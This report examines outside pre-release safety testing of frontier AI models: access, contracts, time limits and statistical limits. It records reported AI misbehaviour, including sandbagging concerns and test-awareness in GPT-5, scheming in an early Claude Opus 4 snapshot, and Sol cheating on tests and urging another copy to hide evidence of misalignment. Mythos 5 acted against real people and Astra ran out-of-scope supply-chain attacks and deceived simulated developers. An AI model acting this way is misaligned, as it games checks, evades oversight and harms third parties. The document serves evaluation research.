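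ARC Evals also contributed to the confusion. It said on its home page that it partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems and might one day certify companies. Further down, it said that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

### The gap from 2023 to 2024

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had continuing access to models before release. As far as he could tell from public information, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic were not giving any outside evaluator pre-release access to test for dangerous capabilities, although they had promised governments in 2023 that they would submit to outside red-teaming.

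He didn't count red-teaming as a substitute for outside evaluation. In his rough comparison, a red-teamer is a subject expert who spends about 10 hours trying to get a model to produce something dangerous, while an outside evaluation team specialises in elicitation and brings standardised tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop.

METR's list of evaluations fits his account. The next entry after March 2023 is for GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, almost 17 months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* also includes outside assessments of the model's autonomous abilities. But the list covers published work, so a confidential test might not appear on it. METR also said on its website that companies had given it "some kinds of non-public access" and free computing power for research, without formal commitments on access.

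The developers may not have been solely responsible for the gap. METR said its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which it could do without becoming an auditor. Whether it took on more tests would depend partly on whether it could hire enough people and whether companies and governments wanted the work done.

Stein-Perlman found one recent exception, Google DeepMind, which had shared its Gemini models with outside groups that apparently included the UK's AI Safety Institute. He considered this access minimal. DeepMind had kept the safety training on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept the filters on for Ultra, and not allowed fine-tuning.

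According to DeepMind's own report, *Gemini* (2023), outside groups had black-box access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra for several weeks. The filters were on by default, but groups using the programmatic interface could turn some of them down or off. DeepMind wanted most testing done with the filters on, to test what users would encounter, including protections outside the model itself.

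That approach tests the product's safeguards but does not show what the model could do if they failed. AI Lab Watch proposed that, for each safeguard, the developer should either turn it off for the evaluators or explicitly claim that users cannot defeat it, so that the developer's safety case depends on that claim. DeepMind was still giving outside testers black-box access in 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro over a number of weeks, using methods they chose themselves.

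### What early access costs a developer

Anthropic gave the most direct account of what outside testing had required of it. The company had expected its work with ARC to be straightforward, but the tests needed "significant science and engineering support". Some of its staff helped full time, which took them away from Anthropic's own evaluations. The company gave no figures for the hours or money involved.

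Stein-Perlman accepted that fine-tuning access or close support might be difficult to provide, but he could not understand why plain API access would be. He thought a developer could give evaluators the version that customers were about to receive, along with an unfiltered, helpful-only version, and let them test both on their own.

Anthropic's experience partly supports him. In the same post, the company says it gave API access to the Stanford researchers who run HELM, a large collection of standard tests, and that this took no significant engineering effort. DeepMind had also offered Ultra to outside groups through its cloud API.

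The HELM example also shows a weakness in his argument. HELM prompted every model the same way, but Anthropic had trained Claude to use a particular text format, and Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic replies without it. Anthropic concluded that HELM gave a misleading impression of Claude's performance. In a test for dangerous abilities, a mistake like this could make a capable model look safe. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes similarly worried that people would test for dangerous abilities without properly eliciting them and conclude too quickly that a model lacked them.

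Anthropic thought that this had limited ARC's work. After reading the final report, its staff realised that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about ARC's methods. Evaluators usually keep those details from the developer so that it can't prepare the model for the test. API access may therefore be easy to provide while a good test remains hard to run, and the developer's help can make the result less independent. This is a reason to offer help along with access, not to withhold access, because a team with only an API can still discover that a model succeeds at something dangerous.

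There are also two practical objections. An unreleased model may not yet run on the stable systems that serve customers, so engineers would have to keep it online and control who could use it while they were still making changes. Producing a version without safety training may also take extra work. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions better and to give fewer unsafe answers in the same stage, so it could not simply leave out the safety training. But a developer that tests its own models for dangerous abilities needs such a version anyway, and sharing it probably takes little extra work.

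Stein-Perlman acknowledged the risk of leaks. Early testers might reveal a release date, a new feature such as image input, the strength of the model, or examples of it misbehaving. He gave no examples of evaluators leaking anything, so it is hard to say how large the risk was. OpenAI had already engaged more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4, so a small team bound by a confidentiality agreement would probably have added little to the risk. A larger evaluation programme might add more, since outsiders would hold thousands of the model's replies.

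Leaking a release date helps competitors and does little for public safety, and the date no longer needs protecting once the product is on sale. The public has good reason to want to know about a model's dangerous behaviour, even if disclosing it may embarrass the developer. The agreement that covered ARC Evals' work restricted both kinds of disclosure. A contract could instead protect product plans until launch and let evaluators publish their safety findings afterwards, which would address most of the concern about secrecy.

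Access has grown since then. METR lists eleven further evaluation reports made in partnership with developers between August 2024 and September 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on unpublished evidence from inside Anthropic.

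## Pre-release tests under contract, 2025 to 2026

By the summer of 2025, METR had much better access to unreleased models than in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. OpenAI gave it a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR sent back preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects these dates from public statements. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

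### GPT-5, from first checkpoint to publication

METR looked for signs that GPT-5 could contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR examined whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or spread and sustain itself ("rogue replication"), which ARC Evals had also looked for in GPT-4.

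Much of the evidence came from METR's time-horizon test. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, *P*(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing it, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

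GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR considered GPT-5's result in line with the long-term trend and far below what any of the three dangers would require. It tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely and would probably remain so after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

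Any customer with the same tasks could have measured the time horizon after the launch. METR could also read the model's reasoning in some assessments, and OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for.

METR wanted to see the reasoning because a model might sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. METR had seen no sign of this in o3's outputs earlier in the year, but OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 system card that sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable in outputs. For GPT-5, METR used a monitor built on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to review 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but people who read the reasoning noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

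Apollo Research also had access to GPT-5's reasoning, with a cap on the number of requests. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4 percent of more than 4,600 samples designed to provoke deception, compared with 8 percent for o3. The reasoning made this improvement harder to interpret, because GPT-5 often considered what a "grader" would want and showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have come from recognising a test. A tester who saw only the answers would not have had this evidence.

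METR published its report on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI explains in the system card that the best time to act on a bad result would have passed by then, because the risks METR was studying also arise from internal use of a model and theft of its weights.

### What METR had to take on trust

The background information came largely through an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about how OpenAI had trained the model and what it knew about the model's abilities. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no method that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

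An evaluator can't confirm such answers by sending requests to the model. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true. If OpenAI had been mistaken about its training process, METR's conclusion could have been wrong even though METR had run its tests correctly.

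In the same report, METR estimated that OpenAI's models would probably have a time horizon below 20 hours for the next six months, which it considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying. METR based this estimate partly on confidential information from OpenAI, which it said made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. It could not tell readers what the information was, which makes the estimate harder for them to check.

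METR had assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it did not make a general assessment of this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It said a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

Even so, the checklist was an improvement. Without answers from the developer, an evaluator has to guess at the same facts, and a company's specific written answers can at least be proved wrong later.

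### How long testers had

The table below compares the time given to outside evaluators. The o3 figure comes from OpenAI's system card, and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure comes from METR's report. The others are from miclchen, who quotes the relevant reports and system cards.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | Not stated |
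| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint received 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

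These figures are not strictly comparable. Some describe how long the evaluator worked, and others how long it had access. METR gave the time for o3 as three weeks, not 15 days. The tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 took place before the European Union published its guideline of at least 20 business days.

GPT-5 came closest to that guideline. Twenty weekdays passed between METR's first access and the launch, but METR had to share preliminary results on the 17th, and it is unclear whether its access continued after that. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

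A two-week test period can also include much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and a second on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR shared a draft of its report on 14 November and published it on 19 November. Apart from those that clearly concern the early checkpoint, all the results in the report date from after the warning, so METR collected its main results in a week at most.

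Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Declining was probably more useful to readers than presenting a weak result as reassurance, but it left them without Apollo's judgement on scheming.

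On 11 April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply reduced its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

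The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. These tests can involve fine-tuning a model on specially collected data. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires steps such as fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

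METR's experience only partly fits the newspaper's account. OpenAI gave it six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, 15 with o3 and about three weeks with GPT-5. METR's testing time was increasing when the article appeared, though from a very low starting point. Other testers may well have had only days with o3. The six months for GPT-4 is also a poor baseline for outside tests, since it seems to cover all of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but it did not say how long each had access.

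OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were nearly identical is harder to assess, because outsiders rarely get to test both versions thoroughly. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max bug shows that even a checkpoint labeled final can have problems that make earlier results unreliable.

### What a few runs can rule out

An evaluator with little time can make only a few attempts at each task. If an agent fails all *n* of them, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its true success rate *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of that many failures in a row, falls to 5 percent:

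*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failures in ten runs do not rule out a success rate as high as 26 percent, because an agent with that rate would still fail all ten runs in about one test out of 20. An attacker who can keep trying can succeed with a much lower rate.

| Runs without a success | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

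METR used samples of about this size in some of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It placed the model in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, leak information or let a person die, and ran each one ten times. The model never took the harmful action. For any single scenario, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. Pooling all 30 runs would lower the limit to about 10 percent, but only if the model were equally likely to misbehave in each scenario.

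METR also gave the model two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, three with the early checkpoint and two with the later one. Five failures per project are consistent with a success rate as high as 45 percent, and the later checkpoint's two are consistent with a rate as high as 78 percent.

METR had results from 170 tasks of different lengths, so it did not base its overall conclusion on these small samples. Results from tasks of different lengths support one another because an agent that often fails two-hour tasks is unlikely to succeed regularly at 20-hour ones. METR also described its sample of reasoning transcripts as very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it. An evaluator testing for one specific ability, such as designing a particular weapon, may have no such set of related tasks.

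With more time, the evaluator can repeat long tasks, which are slow and use a lot of computing power. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. The evaluator can also improve its harness after seeing why the agent failed. This may matter more than repetition, because the formula accounts only for bad luck. If the agent failed because it lacked a suitable tool, another 50 runs would give the same misleading result. Strictly speaking, the evaluator has to start counting again whenever the developer supplies a new checkpoint.

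### What the contracts allow evaluators to publish

The contract excerpts from November 2025 require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under these terms, OpenAI treats the outputs of its "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish.

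Testers can publish results much more easily after a launch if they concern the version that customers receive. One contract excerpt exempts noncommercial research or academic publications about generally available versions from its publication restriction. METR says it is free to publish the parts of its evaluations that depend only on public information. After a launch, a tester could also repeat an experiment through the public API and publish that result.

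The definition covers "versions and snapshots" as well as whole models. On a plain reading, results from an early checkpoint may stay confidential even after OpenAI releases a later version of the same model. This matters because testers often have time to study only early checkpoints.

If OpenAI never releases a model, outside evaluators cannot wait for a launch to publish their findings, and they have no public version on which to repeat their tests. They can still publish with OpenAI's approval. One of the contract excerpts ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. Under those terms, a group that tested an unreleased model in November 2025 might be able to publish in November 2027, when the findings would be mostly of historical interest. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular evaluator's contract may not contain every clause.

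The restriction is most serious for a model that a company uses only internally. METR's concerns about sabotage, theft and automated research apply even without a public launch. If an evaluator found such a model dangerous, it could warn OpenAI, but OpenAI would decide whether anyone else heard about it. The excerpts allow disclosures required by law or a court but contain no exception for warning the public about a danger. Some also treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so outsiders knew little about these rules until OpenAI published them. The excerpts predate OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators.

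OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or through credit for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline the money, including METR, which accepts access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Keeping payment independent of results removes the most direct incentive to report good news, but it does not commit OpenAI to inviting the same evaluator back.

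### Why developers want these terms

OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share more than it otherwise could. Testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, selected internal results and, in biology and cybersecurity, versions with fewer safeguards. Some received direct access to the chain of thought. A leak could help criminals if it included a helpful-only model (one not trained to refuse harmful requests), or competitors if it included details of a training method.

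METR accepts much of this and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property. It also had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would not extend to approving conclusions about safety. OpenAI therefore seems to have used less power than the contract gives it. But that understanding depends on the people involved, and a company under pressure could return to the written terms. OpenAI also reviews reports for factual accuracy, and the two sides may disagree about whether a low score reflects the model or the test.

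The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. It notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The Forum's members would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", under confidentiality agreements, while protecting training data and model weights.

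The minimum is hard to determine in advance. METR reported that the background information OpenAI provided gave it much higher confidence in its conclusions about GPT-5 than in those from its earlier pre-release evaluations. A developer that applied the principle strictly might have withheld some of that information, since METR could have run its time-horizon test without any of it.

The Forum and METR also differ on when outsiders should test. The Forum considers open-ended assessments most valuable on representative models that are about to launch or already in use, so that the findings don't just reflect a temporary quirk of development. METR wants assessments before or during training, or with enough margin to cover the next stage of development. Each is right about a different risk, since a test of whether customers can get past the filters needs the finished product, while a test of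 whether a model might sabotage its developer needs to happen before the developer relies on it. The Forum acknowledges that open-ended assessments often take substantial time but does not propose a minimum.

### Unflattering findings that developers let through

Developers sometimes publish outside findings that make them look bad. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, internally or to customers, because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May. It attributed the behaviour largely to the snapshot's extreme readiness to follow system prompt instructions, a problem it said it had also noticed internally and had since mitigated.

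The warning was clear, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But the advice concerned a version that customers never received, and Anthropic could report the problem and its solution together. Publishing the same advice about the model it was about to sell would have been harder.

For its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought. It found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

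The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for fitting the curve, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust.

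METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement could not establish it. Readers would not have known this if METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure.

Access to the model's reasoning probably helped METR recognise the cheating. In METR's review of GPT-5 the year before, automated reading of the reasoning had detected many such cases. METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI separately told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

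METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see. Training against the chain of thought could have taught the model to hide its intentions, but OpenAI had avoided doing this, and its monitoring had caught the incidents. METR therefore thought that more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power, would probably show up too. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

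OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The published cases cannot show how often developers use such a right, since a blocked report would probably remain confidential.

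METR's main remaining problem with Sol was determining whether training is making models behave better or merely teaching them to evade the monitors. A freer contract would not have solved this problem, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR considers the question impossible to settle with a traditional pre-release test.

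## Government testers: the UK and US institutes

Government testers in Britain and the United States, like nonprofits such as METR, have relied on developers' consent to see models before release. They have often received deeper access than private groups. But in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had examined them.

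### From Bletchley to the first agreements

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the month of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Developers had promised governments that year to submit to outside red-teaming, but no British law required them to do so. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model.

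The promises of 2023 had produced little early access by May 2024. Stein-Perlman could find only one recent exception, Google DeepMind, which had apparently given UK AISI limited access. In February, UK AISI had announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. Both accounts could be true if only one developer was cooperating, and Stein-Perlman could not see confidential tests.

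UK AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. By then, the US government had created its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in April the two institutes had agreed to run joint tests and share access to models.

At the end of August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that promised the US institute access to major models before and after public release. The memoranda were not legally binding. The British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. About a year after Bletchley, the testing system that governments had wanted was working for at least two developers.

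Both institutes later dropped "Safety" from their names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day.

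CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's announcement gives some idea of those priorities, describing CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government and listing "the state of international AI competition" among the things its work should help officials understand. The announcement doesn't cover how long CAISI gets with each model, who decides what it may publish, or what happens if a model does badly, so it is hard to tell how independent the tests are.

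### What government testers receive

NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Private evaluators sometimes get these too, as SecureBio and METR have, but they would find it much harder to match CAISI's ability to test in classified settings with specialists from across the government. Checking whether a model's detailed answer about a weapon is correct, for example, may require secret information.

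UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. The most detailed public description of its access comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025, the institute tried to defeat the safeguards that were meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it:

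- prototypes of the safeguards that were not public
- helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor users' conversations
- test configurations with some protections switched off.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts for misuse. A university researcher who tried the same attacks through the public API might have lost access within days.

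The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by retraining some filters, changing product settings and fixing how it enforced its rules. By the end, the institute could still find attacks that worked across many harmful requests, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start of the work.

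Unlike METR, which assessed GPT-5 and reported on it, UK AISI helped OpenAI improve its product over several months. That probably did more for customers' safety than a single test before launch, but it meant the institute was partly examining safeguards it had helped to design. OpenAI also notes that the inside information it gave UK AISI let the institute find some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the danger to the public.

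CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had early access to the product but did its red-teaming on the released version, so customers may have been exposed to the flaws for a while.

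Deep access has also caused trouble. In 2026, during a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had the developer's cyber filters switched off, which it said was common practice when measuring a model's full ability. It disclosed the incident, notified the software platform GitHub, and in October described changes to the security of its tests and the work remaining. The institute stressed that the model had not broken out of a sealed environment. This partly defends the containment software, but it also means the institute's own settings made the incident possible.

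### The UK institute's results on Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. It did better than previous models on short security puzzles and much better on simulations of multi-step attacks. Soon afterwards, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. In May, it reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, that the doubling was getting faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

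A developer can test its own restricted model but usually can't run a rival's. Several developers gave UK AISI access to their models, so it could compare them on the same scale, including a model that ordinary customers could not buy.

AISI studied GPT-6 Astra's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Before OpenAI released the model, the institute tested whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise, particularly through supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber filters were off and that another language model simulated Astra's entire environment, so Astra affected no real systems.

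Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. It also deceived simulated developers with fake identities and argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make clear that only local, listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Unlike the two earlier models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

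UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model may behave differently if it detects signs that its targets are fake, which could make the figure too high or too low. The test also ran the model without the filters that are supposed to block this behaviour in the product. The institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Even with these limits, the result gave readers information missing from OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for Astra, while the institute found that Astra did worse than Sol. Both findings may be correct, since they came from different tests. But the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that independent findings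 of simulated attacks appeared in the system card and not in the announcement. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought that Astra had largely solved the problem.

In December the institute published a test of Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It had spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The table combines the two sets of results. Run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

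| OpenAI model | Runs with a complete unsanctioned attack (September report) | Zero Energy runs solved (December report) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 11 of 11 uninterrupted runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in this test | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence despite the small sample, because they make a true success rate below about 78 percent unlikely under these conditions.

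A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. Nobody was defending the network, and the safeguards were off. The institute still called its findings a "floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the original research it had seen the models do led it to think their abilities went further. That may be right about the models' skill, but the setup error and lack of defenders made this test easier than breaking into a well-run company from outside. UK AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network in the next version of the test.

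Government testers can also pass on warnings quickly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the UK institute gave its findings to the prime minister before publishing them. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and urged them to reassess their defences. A nonprofit that published the same test results could not have issued that advice with the same authority.

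### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test it beforehand, although similar US organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

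Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, likewise wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access.

The reason is much less clear. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. That suggests the government had some say, but it doesn't explain the decision. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, which would make the decision at least partly Anthropic's own.

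On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before America's partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" because the developers were American companies.

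A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to reporters. The request very probably happened, since an American official defended it and a British official separately confirmed it, but nobody involved had acknowledged it on the record.

It is less certain that the request caused the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause. None of these accounts dates the request, so it could have come before or after the 1 September launch. The senior official's reference to a standing policy fits a date before the launch. But if the policy already applied in August, it did not stop UK AISI from testing Astra before release. US agencies may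 have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been applied less consistently than the official suggested.

There is even less evidence about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models released on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports a second refusal by Anthropic in its subheading but treats it as unconfirmed in the text. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

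The British government avoided criticising either Washington or the companies. Its spokespeople pointed to the test of Astra and said that no country could tackle these risks alone. De Zoete told the committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented industry-wide jumps in capability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. His description may have been fair, but an institute that depends on goodwill has reason not to complain publicly about losing it, much as METR has reason to stay on good terms with developers.

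The companies also had reason to take a request from the US government seriously. In June the government had temporarily banned foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the risk of a jailbreak, and Anthropic had suspended both models for all its customers. ITPro reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access. A developer with that experience would probably not treat the next request as optional, even if no law required it to comply.

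### How things stood in December 2026

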